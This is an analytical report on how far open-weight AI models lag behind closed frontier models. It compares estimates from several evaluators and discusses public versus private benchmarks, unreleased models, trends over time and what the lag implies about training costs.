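Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has at least three published lag estimates. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate was about 16 months, the time Llama took to match the first GPT-4. Raschka puts the lag at 71 days, counting from OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o to Llama's release in July 2024, and by Epoch AI's rating the lag was zero.

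The best closed models hardly improved in that period. Cloutier and colleagues explain that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. Because closed models score so close together, a difference of a point or two determines whether an open-weight model matches a closed model that is a month old or one that is a year old.

Results for newer models vary just as much. In 2026 several groups measured the same two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used scores from the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests on DeepSeek's model in the spring and followed with *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested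 both models, but only on hacking skills, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Open-weight model | Tests | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General tests (CAISI) | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
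| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | General tests (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the smallest lag on record by one measure and a lag of eight months by another. At release, GLM-5.2 was further behind than DeepSeek V4 Pro on the Intelligence Index, but less far behind on the two governments' tests.

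### Public and private tests

Part of the disagreement comes from who chooses the tests and who can see them. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before it had any results, and included some that are not public. On one of these, PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a non-public set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. But on public tests of mathematics and science, V4 Pro was never more than six points behind.

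Secrecy doesn't fully explain the gap, because V4 Pro also scored 32% to GPT-5.5's 71% on a public set of hacking challenges. Most of the mathematics scores were above 95%, which leaves little room for a difference even if one model is far better. A developer that mainly reports tests like these will seem close to the frontier even if it hasn't cheated.

Still, the pattern extends beyond one model. Across 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, open-weight models in the spring of 2026 were roughly 8–10 months behind closed models on the private tests and 4–6 months behind on the public ones. The most likely reason is that developers train on tasks that closely resemble the public tests, and open-weight developers do this more. Cloutier and colleagues describe how easy it is to train this way. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly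 because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

Some testing conditions make open-weight models look worse than they are. Testers often use outside hosting companies to keep private test questions away from the developer, and these companies sometimes run the models badly. UK AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Such problems probably don't explain the eight-month lag measured for V4 Pro, because CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check for errors.

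The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6–7 months in cybersecurity as of October 2026. On a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. Closed models lead by a wide margin at finding several facts in a million-token text, where Mozilla reports 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Kimi K3 debuted in first place in a ranking of models that write website code, which is based on blind votes by developers.

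### Why eight points is not four months

For early 2026, Epoch AI reports an average score gap of 8 points (90% interval 7–11) and an average lag of four months. The score gap compares the current leading open-weight and closed models, while the lag depends on which earlier closed models count as matched. The lag can therefore be shorter than the almost seven months it would take to gain eight points at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year.

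On May 28, 2026, the last day of the analysis, the best closed model was GPT-5.5 Pro with 159.4 points and the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6 with 151.6, a gap of 7.8 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored higher than Kimi K2.6, with 153.5, when it came out on November 18, 2025. Counting from that day, the lag was 191 days, or a little over six months, which is close to what the frontier's pace of improvement implies.

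But every score has a margin of error. To allow for this, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Suppose Kimi K2.6 passes this test against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 2.6 points more than Kimi, but fails it against Claude Opus 4.6. The lag then starts only on February 5, 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, and is 112 days, or just under four months.

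Raschka makes no allowance for near-ties, so the 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro are more comparable with Epoch AI's six-month figure than with its four-month one. A drop from six months to 93 days would be a large improvement in half a year, but the two figures come from different indexes, and Epoch AI's is an average while Raschka's describes a single day.

### What closed developers haven't released

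All these figures compare models that the public can use, but closed developers have their models for months before releasing them. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They assume that training of Anthropic's Claude Mythos ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Claude Fable 5.

Amazon's Ergo scores about the same as Fable 5. If the count started when Anthropic finished training Fable 5, Ergo's lag on December 3 would be 291 days instead of 177. The true lag is somewhat less than 291 days, because Amazon must also have had Ergo for a while before publishing it.

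Some models reach only selected users. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 without a general release, was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. Anthropic had already paid for this lead, but the public indexes didn't yet show it. The lead therefore matters for judging what spending buys, though not for a company choosing a model to use today.

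It is less clear whether this hidden part of the lead is growing. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the GPT-4 era. If models now reach the public sooner after training, a constant public lag would mean that the private lag is shrinking. But this rests on dates for only two models, one of them assumed.

### Whether the lag has grown

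Sources that cover several years differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Using the current version of the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb finds that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to 2–3.5 months by the spring of 2026. On the 17 benchmarks mentioned above, however, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has since grown on both public and private tests.

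Much of this disagreement is about whether to start the trend line at V3 or R1. The two came out less than four weeks apart, but a line drawn from V3 slopes steeply down, while one drawn from R1 can easily slope up. The 9.8-month figure is also doubtful, because the index consists of tests that are hard for today's models. Models from 2023 and 2024 score near the bottom, where their order depends partly on luck.

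Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, showed how misleading a single index can be. A straight line through the lag on the Intelligence Index reached zero on the date in the title. Dborin did not take this forecast seriously and repeated the calculation for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag across these measures barely changed over time, staying just under five months. In coding, the lag fell from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other tests it grew moderately. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on another of the company's indexes.

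The release lags that Raschka gives for well-known models also show no obvious trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days in November.

Two other sources suggest that the lag is shrinking, but neither is strong evidence. Cloutier and colleagues report a halving of catch-up times, but the trend covers only three eras and depends on which model marks the start of the latest one. They chose Claude Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests. Measured from GPT-5.2, the time open-weight models took to catch up fell by less than a third, from 8.5 months in the reasoning era to six months.

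Mozilla estimates that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If that continued, open-weight models would close about 0.4 months of their lag each month and catch up in about eleven months. But the estimate is fragile. Mozilla calls its calculation a "simplified reproduction" based on data from the evaluation group METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the group may skip some releases, and a single missing model can change the slope of a short series. Other analysts put the recent doubling time of closed models at about four months. At that rate, both groups would improve almost equally fast and the lag would hardly change.

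In cybersecurity, UK AISI measured a lag of 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4–7 months for those it tested in 2026. It cautions that these measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3 had not matched them by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test of 41 tasks, those American models ran their own code on the target in about half the tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

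Score gaps have also gone up and down. Shrivastava (2026) gives figures from the first edition of Mozilla's report in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024, 0.5 in August 2024 and almost nothing in February 2025, but the lead was back up to 3.3 in mid-2026. On the ECI, the gap averaged 7 points up to October 2025 and 8 points in early 2026. Mozilla puts it at 5 points on September 1.

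The two ECI studies provide the closest to a like-for-like comparison over time. The average lag rose from 3.5 months to 4, and the midpoints of the two periods are about 1.8 years apart, so the lag grew by 0.3 months a year. But given the uncertainty in the earlier figure alone, the true change could be anything from a fall of 0.7 months a year to a rise of 1.6. The studies also average differently, one over score levels and the other over days, which could easily account for the half-month rise.

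The measurements best support a lag that has stayed roughly level since 2023, with swings of several months in both directions. The range just given includes much of the one or two months a year that unequal budgets might add to the lag, so an effect of that size could exist undetected.

### What this says about cost

The measurements rule out the most drastic forecast, that open-weight models would stop improving. Their lag was about four months in January 2025 and three months on December 3, 2026. If they had stopped improving after DeepSeek-R1, the lag would have grown to almost 27 months by that date.

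It also shows that training costs can rise tenfold without a clear increase in the lag. This is evidence against treating rising costs as sufficient proof that open-weight models must fall behind. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when closed developers' compute grows faster than that of their open-weight rivals, because it isn't clear that this has happened yet.

There are few independent observations. Only 23 of the 324 open-weight models that yaroslavvb tracked set a new record for open-weight models when they came out. A few companies made most of the recent record-setters, and one good or bad model can change the lag by two months.

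The arrival of reasoning models, American export controls, distillation and Meta's break from publishing large models also affected the lag over the same years, so the measurements don't isolate the effect of rising costs. If rising costs had added two months to the lag and distillation had removed two, the two effects would have cancelled out in the measurements.

Comparing Amazon with Moonshot removes one of these complications. Amazon has far more money than Moonshot and can buy any chip it likes, yet on December 3 its best open-weight model was 84 days further behind than Moonshot's. Money and chips clearly aren't the only things that determine the lag, at least when a rich company is still learning to build frontier models. But this is only one pair of companies, and we can't tell from Amazon's wealth how much it spent on Ergo.

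The record also trails spending, since models released in 2026 partly reflect decisions made in 2024 and 2025 to build data centers. The delays that Chinese developers reported in November don't appear in any of these figures. If no open-weight model beats Kimi K3.1 Pro before July 1, 2027, its lag will have reached 303 days by then.
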